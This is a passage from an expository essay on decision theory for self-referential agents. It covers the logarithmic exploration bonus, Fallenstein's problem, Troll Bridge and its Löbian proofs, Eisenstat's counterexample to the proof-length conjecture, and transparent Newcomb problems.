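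Mennen's agent estimates utilities with gradually increasing computing power and can commit itself as it does so. If it commits to one box early, the predictor can simulate it up to that point and then prove that it will take one box whatever it computes afterwards. A commenter tried to block this with a rule that the agent gets nothing unless it first outputs a full simulation of the predictor. Mennen replied that the agent could split its output into parts and commit to the part about the boxes first, which would need a more complicated algorithm. In a harder variant, the description of the problem is encrypted and the simulation is the key, so the agent has to simulate the predictor before it knows there are any boxes. Mennen had no good answer to this, but suggested that the agent might model the predictor without using what it had already computed.

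### The logarithmic bonus

Mennen's approach also treated contradictions as leading to infinite utility, as the chicken rule in effect does. Kosoy at first thought that this would probably fail in real models of logical uncertainty. When Mennen asked why, Kosoy began writing an explanation, tried to anticipate the loopholes, and concluded that the idea works after all if the bonus is graded. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

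$$E(U \mid a) - T \log \Pr(a),$$

where *T* is a small positive constant. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the second term adds to the score. With *T* = 1 and natural logarithms, the bonus is 0.7 for an action with probability one half, 4.6 for 1 per cent and 13.8 for one in a million. It grows without limit as the agent becomes certain that it will not take the action, and infinite utility is the limiting case.

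What this agent does in the five-and-ten problem follows from the formula. Let *p* be the probability it gives to taking the 5, and let *T* be 1. If the 5 has the higher score, the agent takes it, so a low *p* was a mistake. If the 10 has the higher score, the agent takes that, and *p* should have been lower. Its beliefs about itself can be accurate only if the scores are equal:

$$5 - \ln p = 10 - \ln(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-5}.$$

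This gives *p* ≈ 0.0067, so the agent takes the worse bill about 0.7 per cent of the time. In general, the scores are equal when each action's probability is proportional to *exp(U/T)*. The choice of *T* determines how much the agent gives up:

| T | Probability of taking the 5 | Average loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.34 |

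The rule therefore works like a threshold that changes with the stakes. An action worth −1,000 has a probability of about *e*⁻¹⁰¹⁰ when *T* is 1, so the agent will never take it in practice, whereas uniform exploration takes it as often as any other action. The agent is indifferent when the scores are equal, so choosing each bill with these probabilities is consistent with the rule, whereas no probabilities were consistent with the fixed threshold of 1 per cent.

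The agent's program can be deterministic and still take the 5 in about 0.7 per cent of a long series of similar problems, in a pattern the agent is too limited to predict. Kosoy describes this as a kind of pseudorandomization that arises naturally, whereas earlier designs needed an arbitrary pseudorandom function added by hand.

The same probabilities appear in other work with different aims. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* calls agents that choose this way "thermalizers", by analogy with temperature in physics, and has them maximize expected utility plus *T* times the entropy of their choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. (It uses powers of 2 instead of *e*, so with *T* = 1 the agent would take the 5 about 3 per cent of the time.) In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010), an agent weighs utility against a penalty for moving away from a reference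 distribution. The penalty represents limited resources, and ignoring it gives ordinary maximization. The extra term in Kosoy's proposal has the narrower purpose of keeping every action likely enough for the agent to estimate its value.

### What the bonus costs

The loss of three cents on a ten-dollar choice grows with the number of bad options. If the agent can choose between one action worth 10 and a thousand actions worth 5, and *T* is 1, it takes the best action only 13 per cent of the time and gets 5.65 on average. The loss also depends on the units of utility. Multiplying every utility by ten changes nothing in expected utility theory, but it makes this agent far less likely to choose a worse action, so a designer has to set *T* relative to the stakes. Kosoy suggests letting *T* shrink towards zero as computing resources grow, which makes sense because an agent with more accurate estimates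 can tolerate smaller probabilities.

In return, the agent keeps most of its self-knowledge. Slepnev's agent could not prove that it would have ten dollars for its friend, but an agent with the logarithmic bonus and *T* = 1 can be 99.3 per cent sure of it. This is enough for one promise but not for a long plan, because over a hundred such choices the agent has only about an even chance of taking the ten dollars every time.

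The proposal also depends on how the agent makes its predictions. An agent that reasons about itself needs predictions that remain accurate when its behaviour depends on them, and Kosoy's first construction for this produced random predictions. With random predictions, low probability is not the only source of instability. If an agent knows that it will toss a fair coin to choose between two actions, both are likely, but their probabilities never vary, so a logical estimate of how utility depends on those probabilities can't separate the values of the two actions. Kosoy found no bonus that fixed this. The logarithmic bonus became usable only with a later construction, which makes deterministic predictions.

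Some failures have nothing to do with unstable estimates. Suppose the predictor reasons with stronger axioms than the agent's and puts the million in the box if it proves that the agent will take one box. If its axioms are inconsistent, it proves everything and always fills the box. A commenter described how an agent that trusts itself could then go wrong. The agent expects to take one box, so if it took both, this would be either because it had made a stupid mistake or because the predictor was inconsistent. Let *m* be the probability of the mistake, for which a consistent predictor would leave the box empty, and *i* the probability of the inconsistency. Then

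$$E(U \mid \text{both}) = \frac{1{,}000\,m + 1{,}001{,}000\,i}{m + i},$$

which exceeds 1,000,000 when *i* is more than 999 times *m*. An agent that considers its own mistakes sufficiently rare therefore takes both boxes, and its trust in itself was misplaced.

Mennen had no proof that the algorithm avoids this and came to consider it a serious concern. The agent would behave reasonably only if it did not trust itself too much, and that limited trust would be terrible for problems that need a sequence of decisions. The logarithmic bonus might help, since it guarantees some mistakes, but only if *T* is large enough to keep *m* from becoming tiny compared with *i*. Mennen wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something closer to a counterfactual, but had no coherent way to specify it.

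### Learning whether one is exploring

Nisan's environment provides a test for finding such a counterfactual. For each action, the agent outputs a probability distribution over what would happen if it took that action. The environment then calculates the expected utilities and usually takes the best action on the agent's behalf, but in a small fraction of cases it takes an exploratory action.

The agent receives a prior and an observation. The prior accurately describes the agent's own behaviour, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a prior that matches the behaviour it produces. The observation may contain useful facts about the world and may also reveal whether the agent is about to explore. An agent does well if it gets high utility and its distribution for the action it takes is accurate. The test can't directly score the agent's distributions for the actions it doesn't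 take, but inaccurate ones lead to bad choices.

Suppose two envelopes contain 5 and 10, in varying order, and the observation reveals both the order and whether the agent will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on taking either envelope, because exploration gives both a positive probability. It values each at 7.50 and gets 7.50 on average. An agent that updates on the observation knows which envelope contains the 10. If it also knows that it is not exploring, it is certain that it will not take the envelope with the 5, so that envelope's value is 0/0 again, even though taking it had a positive probability before the observation.

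Exploring early doesn't help for long either. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them as computation continues. An agent that uses it can explore at an early stage, when its action is still uncertain. But once later computation reveals what the agent did, the actions it didn't take again have negligible probability.

A natural fix is for the agent to learn about the envelopes from the observation, forget whether it signals exploration, and only then condition on each action. This gives the correct values of 5 and 10. Nisan later used this principle to design an agent that gets the best achievable utility in a revised version of the environment. The agent separates the part of the observation about the world from the part about exploration by choosing the division that, judged in advance, would give it the highest utility. The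 method does not extend to Troll Bridge, where the world penalizes exploration.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also be uncertain about its own actions without ever exploring. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that have beliefs about "universes", which are hypotheses about both how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. The agent uses a weighted mixture of these hypotheses to predict its next action and its next observation. To choose an action, it conditions on each one in turn, as in evidential decision theory.

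To keep the conditional probabilities defined, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history of actions and observations has positive probability. It is enough to include one universe in which everything happens at random. The agent never has to take a bad action to satisfy the requirement, because it applies only to the agent's beliefs.

But a tiny weight can leave an action with a strange value. Suppose an agent is almost sure that it lives in a universe where it takes the 5, and gives a weight of one in a million to a random universe where payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely. If it takes the 10, it must be in the random universe, so it values taking the 10 at 5. The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example reasons similarly when it infers that if it takes its best action, cosmic rays must have hit it. If the agent's hypotheses also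 included universes where it takes the 10 and gets 10, the value would depend on how much weight those universes had.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a similar agent based on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions as well as everything else. Its values are always defined because its prior gives every history positive probability. But if an adversary picks the actions, it can fail to learn an environment whose reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments, but this result covers only what follows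 the actions in the actual history, so it guarantees nothing about actions the agent doesn't take.

Learning creates a further problem for Meulemans and colleagues. If an agent always acts the same way and its predictions converge to the truth, the probability of every other action goes to zero. They define values in the limit by using a series of models that each give every action some probability and that approach the final model. For two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma, model *r* might be

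$$\Pr(\text{both cooperate}) = 1 - \varepsilon_r, \qquad \Pr(\text{both defect}) = \varepsilon_r,$$

with *ε*ᵣ shrinking to zero. In every model, an agent that defects is certain that its copy defects too. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating 2, however small *ε*ᵣ becomes, so both agents cooperate.

The answer depends on the choice of series. If the small probability went to "I defect and my copy cooperates", the models would approach the same certainty of mutual cooperation, but defecting would be worth 3. Meulemans and colleagues settle the matter from outside by introducing a separate distribution *q*, which supplies the probabilities for any action that the true model rules out. If a researcher forces all agents to share the same parameters, that would justify a *q* in which copies always match. A *q* in which the other agents' policies stay fixed gives the usual Nash equilibrium,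 where both defect. An agent's beliefs can also include the missing probabilities from the start. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a "conditional probability system", which lets an agent condition on events it gives probability zero. This makes the value defined but doesn't determine which probabilities are right.

In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, a similar belief comes from experience. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability *α* that the other is a copy. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, cooperating becomes the better choice once

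$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

*m* starts at 1, so the agents cooperate at once only if *α* is above one half. If *α* is 0.2, they defect until *m* falls below 0.25, then cooperate forever. Each agent has to value cooperation before either has tried it, which it can do because its hypotheses include policies that defect for a while and then switch.

When agents must also learn what rewards they will get, almost nothing constrains their beliefs about actions they don't take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent's policy looks best to it and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. For example, an agent may never depart from its policy because it is convinced that doing so would be catastrophic. The same is true of agents that don't predict themselves. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents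 need robust exploration, because the ordinary incentive to gather information is often too weak to overcome such beliefs. The logarithmic bonus would correct only the milder cases. With *T* = 1, an agent that wrongly values the 10 at 0 still takes it about 0.7 per cent of the time and can discover its mistake, but one that values the 10 at −1,000 takes it with probability about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁵.

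## Whether the rules survive a world that responds to the agent's reasons

The chicken rule, random exploration and the logarithmic bonus can each make an agent take an action for a reason other than its expected payoff. This does little harm when the payoff depends only on what the agent does. But when the payoff also depends on why the agent acts, or on what PA proves about it, these rules can lead the agent to turn down its best option.

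### The only worlds in which the agent takes the 10

Benja Fallenstein found an example by changing the five-and-ten problem. Action 2 always gives 5. Action 1 gives 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives 0. Because PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that does take action 1, so a program that takes action 1 without any reasoning gets 10. Modal UDT looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. It takes action 2 and gets 5.

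The explanation involves models of PA, which are structures in which PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Since numbers encode proofs, an extra number can count, inside its model, as a proof of something PA doesn't prove. It can even count as a proof of 0 = 1, although 0 = 1 is false in that model too.

PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. So an agent that looks for a proof of "if I take action 1, the payoff is 10" is in effect checking every model in which it takes action 1. These models are the agent's impossible worlds. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent with the chicken rule takes an action it would normally reject only in the models where PA "proves" that it won't take that action. Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but its search has the same effect.

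In Fallenstein's problem, those are the models where action 1 pays 0. Let R be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". The proof of R uses Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose PA proves R. Then PA also proves that action 1 pays 0, because R describes exactly the case in which it does.
2. Suppose the agent takes action 1. It can always prove that action 2 pays 5, so it would have stopped there unless it had already found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
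3. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1.
4. So if PA proves R, R is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves R.

PA therefore proves that action 1 pays 0, and the agent settles for 5.

In Fallenstein's problem, the agent is confident but wrong. It gets no sign of its error because it finds exactly one payoff for each action, as it does in the ordinary five-and-ten problem. By contrast, in a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, the agent can't prove any payoff and falls back on a fixed action, so its ignorance is at least visible.

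Stronger axioms help only in some worlds. An agent that also assumes that PA is consistent can prove that action 1 pays 10, and takes it. But if the world instead depends on what follows from the stronger axioms, the original proof goes through again.

*A problem with "playing chicken with the universe"* (2013) raises an objection to the chicken rule that also depends on models in which PA is inconsistent. It concerns D-first and C-first, the two prisoner's dilemma agents that apply the rule to their actions in different orders. A commenter suggested that the agent instead go through all of PA's theorems and take the first action that one of them rules out. But two agents may go through the theorems in different orders, which brings the problem back.

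### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a similar problem that Abram Demski presents as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion:

```
world():
    if agent() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
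    if agent() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0
```

The agent searches for proofs from the best payoff down, checking crossing first, and stays off the bridge if it finds nothing. Let K be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves K.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. It can prove that staying off pays 0, so it crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
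3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. From this, PA also proves that crossing pays 10, since the antecedent is false. An agent with a proof that crossing pays 10 crosses, and PA can check this too. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
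6. So if PA proves K, K is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves K.

The agent proves that crossing pays −10 and that staying off pays 0, so it stays off. (Demski's version makes the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. Supposing K's provability first avoids the difficulty.)

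The agent's reason for refusing to cross looks wrong to Demski, though he doesn't object to the refusal itself. The agent should be unsure what would happen on the bridge, but it is certain of an explosion. It also reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. Even without these errors, an agent that acts only on proofs couldn't justify crossing, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which the agent can't prove.

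Demski thinks the agent treats its own action as evidence, much as evidential decision theory does. Troll Bridge resembles the case of the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Inconsistency plays the lesion's role, since it would cause both the agent's crossing and the explosion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because the usual version is less satisfactory.

### When the loss is a millionth of a point

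Demski also considers an agent that can weigh risks, using a probability distribution that assigns one to whatever PA proves and zero to whatever PA refutes. The agent crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, and stays off if its probability of staying off is zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays off in a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned crossing a probability of zero.

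Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, but the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of anything PA proves, so crossing can't have had the higher expected utility. The agent must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of zero, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does.

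The size of the loss plays no part in the argument. Replace −10 with −0.000001, and let *q* be the agent's probability that the bridge blows up if it crosses. Crossing is then worth

$$10(1-q) - 0.000001\,q,$$

which is positive unless the agent is at least 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion. An agent with any real doubt would cross. But the proof sets *q* to one, whatever the agent thought before about the soundness of its own logic, so it gives up 10 to avoid losing a millionth. This is a much worse result than the refusal of the purely proof-based agent, and it is the version of Troll Bridge that most needs an answer.

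### An agent that has crossed safely before

Demski lets the troll blow up the bridge on exploration rounds as well, because an agent that crosses at random is also crossing for some reason other than the merits of crossing. The agent therefore can't learn from random crossings that the bridge holds. If PA proves that crossing is bad in some round, an agent that crosses in that round is either exploring or acting on the rule about probability zero. The bridge blows up in both cases, so the Löbian argument still works.

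The result is stranger for an agent that uses logical induction. Such an agent may start by believing that the bridge is safe and collect 10 each round by crossing it. Then it finds the proof and stops crossing except when it explores. After that, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent steps on it, so the agent's new experience agrees with the proof.

Demski leaves out the full proof for this case, but an earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), sketches it. In that post, the agent picks its policy using an early, less informed stage of its own reasoning. This helps in problems such as Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent can do worse by knowing too much. It doesn't help with the troll, because the early stage also becomes better informed over time and eventually finds the proof.

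Logical induction works like a market in which simple programs bet on sentences. A commenter who doubted the sketch asked what would happen if a program whose bets favoured crossing began with 90 per cent of the money. Demski replied that if a sentence's price jumps to certainty once it is proved, the program loses its bets as soon as a proof appears that crossing is bad. Demski was less sure about a market in which the price moves towards certainty quickly but not immediately, and agreed that the argument needed more checking.

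An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs. A troll that punishes exploration can keep such an agent off the bridge if the agent starts out pessimistic, but an optimistic one crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. Demski therefore doesn't count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, where the agent ends up refusing to cross whatever it believed at the start.

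### Short proofs and genuine consequences

Eisenstat designed the problem to refute a conjecture that Scott Garrabrant had proposed at a MIRI workshop on decision theory. The conjecture was that if "if A then C" has a much shorter proof than "if A then not C", then C is a genuine consequence of supposing A. This fits many ordinary cases. For example, 3SAT is a standard problem about satisfying many logical constraints at once. There is a fairly short proof, based on how the problems are related, that if 3SAT had a fast algorithm, so would every problem with quickly checkable answers. If no fast algorithm for 3SAT exists, the opposite conclusion is also provable as a material conditional, because the antecedent is false, but only by first proving that no such algorithm exists, which is presumably much harder.

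Garrabrant left "much shorter" undefined because most definitions seemed arbitrary, and under a formal one no single pair of sentences could have been a counterexample. He also didn't specify the proof system, so that nobody could refute the conjecture with a technicality about which system has the short proof. Workshop participants expected to find a counterexample quickly. When they didn't, they began to call the conjecture the "trolljecture".

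*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's refutation in a simple form:

```
world():
    if agent() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
    if agent() = 1, return 0
    otherwise, return 5

agent():
    if PA proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 10", return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

Suppose the agent returns 1. It does so only if PA proves that returning 1 yields 10, so PA proves this. The agent's run is a finite computation that can be verified in PA, so PA also proves that the agent returns 1. PA therefore proves that world() returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So PA is inconsistent, and world() returns 0.

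PA can prove that returning 1 yields 0. There is no proof at all in PA that it yields anything else, because PA has a model in which PA is "inconsistent" and the agent returns 1 and gets 0. According to the conjecture, 0 is therefore the genuine consequence of returning 1. But PA is in fact consistent, so it seems that the agent would have got 10 by returning 1.

Comparing a short proof with a nonexistent one may seem unfair. Eisenstat answers this objection by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length *n*. The argument that returning 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. There is now also a proof in PA that returning 1 yields 10, which simulates the agent and shows that it returns 2. But any such proof must be longer than *n*, because otherwise the agent would find it and return 1.

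Eisenstat says the mistake is the step from "the agent returns 1" to "the search found a proof". The search causes the action, so this step reasons from an effect to its cause, which is valid logic but a poor way to work out what an action would cause. A causal decision theorist would draw a graph and cut the arrow from the search to the action, so that changing the action affects only what comes after it. Nobody had an equivalent operation for logical facts. The diagnosis seems right, and it applies equally to Fallenstein's problem and to Troll Bridge, where the agent concludes from its own crossing that PA must be inconsistent.

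In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Patrick LaVictoire tried to rescue the conjecture, following a discussion with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. His version scores each claim between 0 and 1, with a high score when the claim has a short proof and its negation has only a long one. It also adds the facts to be held fixed to the axioms, even if this makes them inconsistent. In Eisenstat's example, one assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent returns 1. The text of world() then gives a proof in a few lines that the payoff is 10, whereas a proof of any other payoff apparently has to use Gödel's theorem. The claim that the payoff is 10 therefore correctly gets a score near 1.

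Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. He didn't think it was deep, because it is easy to write statements that take a long time to evaluate, wherever they fall in the causal order. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length, building it into a variant of logical induction so that suppositions about impossible worlds get definite answers. But those answers aren't necessarily right, and Eisenstat's examples suggest that proof length alone isn't enough to distinguish causes from effects.

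### Whether the refusal is reasonable

A commenter on Demski's post retold the agent's reasoning in a way that makes it sound sane. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better not cross.

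Demski agreed that this isn't obviously crazy but thought that an agent should rarely, if ever, evaluate an action by reasoning "I would have to be insane to do that". In the example, a chess player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore a mistake. The player rejects a winning move by assuming that making it would mean they are bad at chess, which they have no reason to believe.

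The commenter replied that the inference can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were poor, should be wary of a move that needs precise play afterwards. Demski conceded this and narrowed the complaint to cases where a move looks bad *only* because the player expects to play badly after it. He had no objection to expecting bad play after a move that already looks bad on other grounds.

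The two versions of Troll Bridge get different results on this test. A proof-based agent has an independent reason to stay off the bridge, since it never takes a risk it can't prove to be safe. Demski came to think that its refusal may be closer to the cautious chess player's. A probabilistic agent has no such reason, since it could take the risk and do well on average. It refuses only because of a proof that holds because the agent accepts it. This distinction seems correct, and it means the defence of the refusal covers only the proof-based agent, which is the less troubling case.

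Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditional is right for a spectator but wrong for the agent. A spectator who knows the source code and sees the agent start across should expect an explosion, because the code crosses only if something has gone badly wrong. The agent, however, is asking what its crossing would cause. This fits Eisenstat's diagnosis well but leaves the same gap, because the agent still needs some way to distinguish what its crossing would cause from what it would reveal.

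### Agents that don't know every theorem

The probabilistic argument assumes that the agent is certain of everything PA proves, but no real agent is. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the bridge will hold could apparently cross for that reason alone, without having proved anything, and nothing about PA would then follow from the crossing.

Demski answered that an agent uncertain about logic must still accept a proof it has seen. Once it finds the Löbian proof, its probability falls from 99 per cent to zero. A commenter then asked what "provable" meant. If it means provable in PA, an agent could cross simply because it hadn't found the proof that crossing is bad, so crossing would no longer imply that the agent had acted on the rule about probability zero. If it means "found by this agent's search", the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the search is limited.

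Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, which covers agents that search for proofs only up to some length. This probably answers the objection for agents whose search is long enough and whose behaviour can be analysed in PA. Demski acknowledged that it needs further assumptions, because a limited search may not find the right proof. The bounded version doesn't show that every limited reasoner is at risk.

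Someone who sees the danger could also stop thinking about it. One commenter said they would cross by reasoning that they are generally reasonable, so crossing will probably be fine, and leaving it there. They suggested letting the agent abandon a line of thought, or return to an earlier state of belief if it finds a harmful proof. Demski doubted both ideas. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other estimates had become reliable. And returning to an earlier state doesn't undo all the consequences of having learned something. Suppose a predictor punishes an agent for failing to do some task, but only if the agent has ever realized that the predictor does this. An agent that realizes it and then erases the thought gets punished without knowing how to avoid it.

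### Whether the troll is fair

Losing is weak evidence of bad reasoning when a problem punishes an agent for being the agent it is. For example, modal UDT would lose in a world built to reward only agents that act differently from it, but blaming its reasoning would be odd, because that world would seemingly have punished it whatever it had chosen. Critics of Troll Bridge say the troll does much the same to agents that rely on proofs.

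The troll does have to be tailored to the agent, and what counts as a dumb reason changes from one agent to the next, so no single troll defeats every agent. A commenter noticed that Demski's first argument fails if the agent crosses, instead of staying off, when it finds no proof, because crossing then no longer shows that PA is inconsistent. Demski replied by having the troll also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Similarly, if the probabilistic agent crosses in a tie, the troll must punish that too.

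In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski sets two conditions for a fair version of the troll problem. The agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must in some sense have been able to succeed by crossing. A version in which the troll punishes exploration doesn't meet the first condition for ordinary reinforcement learners. If the troll also punishes every crossing that past success doesn't justify, the first condition is met but the second isn't, because no agent can make the first successful crossing.

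The original Troll Bridge meets both conditions, given that PA is consistent. Fallenstein's problem does too, since a program that takes action 1 gets 10. A reader who thinks the agent's action bears on whether PA is consistent will deny that the agent could have crossed safely, and so will call the problem unfair. Demski regards this as the crux of the dispute. But it is hard to accept that the consistency of arithmetic depends on whether a program crosses a bridge, so the charge of unfairness seems weak against the original troll. The charge is stronger against a troll that punishes anyone whose expectations depart from what logic implies about their actions. Such a troll rewards only agreement with evidential decision theory, and since evidential agents don't cross, nobody can get the 10.

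### What the different views recommend

For a vacuist, "if the agent were to cross, the bridge would blow up" and "if the agent were to cross, it would be safe" are both true, because a fixed program that stays off the bridge could not have crossed. A vacuist can criticize the agent for acting on one of these and ignoring the other, but cannot say that it believed something false. Bonanno's requirement that every option stay open doesn't help either, because the agent already meets it. The agent has not ruled out crossing, and it crosses in some of the worlds it considers possible, though only in worlds where PA is inconsistent. Bonanno's other assumption, that beliefs about one's surroundings don't vary with the action one supposes, would prevent the agent from linking crossing to the inconsistency of PA, but it would also prevent an agent in Newcomb's problem from linking its choice to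 the prediction.

Non-vacuists can hold that the agent is wrong about what would happen if it crossed. In one impossible world, the agent crosses despite its code, and PA is consistent. In another, its code works normally, and PA is inconsistent. The first seems much closer to the actual world, and in it the agent gets 10. Functional decision theory could give the same answer if its graph places the consistency of PA before the agent's algorithm and cuts the link between them. As in earlier cases, someone has to supply the closeness ordering or the graph.

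Demski proposes giving the agent a separate expectation for what would happen under each action, which need not follow from what the agent can prove. For example, the agent might expect 10 from crossing and 0 from staying off. Even supposing PA proves that crossing is bad, this agent still expects 10, so it crosses because crossing looks good to it. The troll then has no reason to blow up the bridge, and the Löbian proof that crossing is bad fails. Without that proof, the agent's ordinary conditional expectation can also be 10.

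Demski argues that if the two expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. It is hard to make them agree without letting proofs dictate both. If the agent's expectation only has to be right for the action it takes, the agent may never learn from experience. Suppose a Newcomb's problem has 1 dollar in the transparent box and possibly 10 dollars in the other. An agent that thinks its choice has no bearing on the prediction takes one box as an experiment and gets 10 dollars. It concludes that taking both boxes would have yielded 11, and nothing it observes later can correct that belief. Demski suggests some ways to tighten the constraint but has not built an agent that meets it.

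The view that an action proved impossible should count as the best suffers most from these problems, because the chicken rule creates the models that mislead the agent. Demski describes this as a catch-22. An agent without the rule can be misled by the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are a risk in far more situations than a troll is, but an agent that follows the rule refuses to cross the bridge because of another proof of the same circular kind. Benson-Tilsen's argument that only the chicken rule guarantees the best result still holds, because it assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's action, but it can't be extended to worlds where the payoff also depends on the agent's reasons.

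A logarithmic bonus helps against a troll that reacts only if PA is inconsistent. The agent may cross for the sake of the bonus even when PA is consistent, so the Löbian proof that crossing is bad breaks down. The bonus doesn't help if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the bonus, even though it doesn't expect crossing to have a higher payoff. The proof then works again, and the agent becomes certain that crossing is bad. With *T* = 1 and a loss of 10, it crosses about once in 22,000 rounds. With a loss of 0.000001, it crosses about half the time, because the two actions are almost equally attractive to it. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge every time the agent crosses, so the agent never gets the 10 for crossing safely.

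An agent that chooses by the worst case doesn't cross the bridge, and this result doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. If the agent's hypothesis allows even one environment where the bridge blows up, the worst case for crossing is a loss, which is worse than the 0 it gets for not crossing. The Nirvana trick changes this only if the designer counts an inconsistent PA as a contradiction and so gives that environment infinite reward. The worst case for crossing is then 10, so the agent crosses.

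It is less clear whether an infra-Bayesian agent faces Troll Bridge in its full form. Demski told Kosoy that the problem is interesting only for agents that give provable sentences a probability of one, which infra-Bayesian agents are not designed to do. Demski thought infra-Bayesian agents might well learn to cross by discarding whichever hypotheses kept them off the bridge, without anyone understanding the correct reasoning. Kosoy suggested studying the question with a version of infra-Bayesianism that includes provability, but did not know what the result would be.

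## What to do on observing something one had ruled out

The agent at Troll Bridge has to value an action it will not take. Agents sometimes also need a plan for an observation they will never make, because someone else may act on that plan. The chicken rule and the logarithmic bonus don't help here, since they apply only to an agent's own actions.

### A box the agent can see into

The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if the agent would take only that box after seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then looks at the boxes and chooses whether to take both or only the large one.

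Suppose the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. The predictor then leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees it full. For this agent, a full box is an impossible observation, yet its response to that observation costs it almost a million dollars. A short program shows why:

```
world():
    if agent("full") = one, box = 1,000,000
    otherwise, box = 0
    if box = 0, choice = agent("empty")
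    otherwise, choice = agent("full")
    if choice = one, return box
    otherwise, return box + 1,000
```

The first line concerns what agent() would return on the input "full". The code of agent() determines this even if the agent never faces a full box, and a predictor could prove the answer without running the program.

The predictor's rule has to specify which observation the agent is responding to. If the predictor tried to fill the large box exactly when the agent will in fact take only that box, it would fail with an agent that takes both boxes on seeing the large one full and only the large one on seeing it empty, because this agent would do the opposite of whatever was predicted.

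The predictor could also ask what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* large box, and fill the box if the agent would still leave the $1,000 behind. The payoffs of the agent's four policies depend on which question the predictor asks:

| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever it sees | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
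| Both if full, one box if empty | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Both, whatever it sees | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy includes an instruction to walk away with nothing if the agent sees an empty box. The agent never has to follow this instruction, because having it ensures that the box is full.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) imagines an agent looking at an empty large box and reports that, according to updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should leave the small box. A reader objected that if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, an agent that sees an empty one should take both. The objection is right about that rule, because in the left-hand column, planning to take both on seeing an empty box never lowers the payoff.

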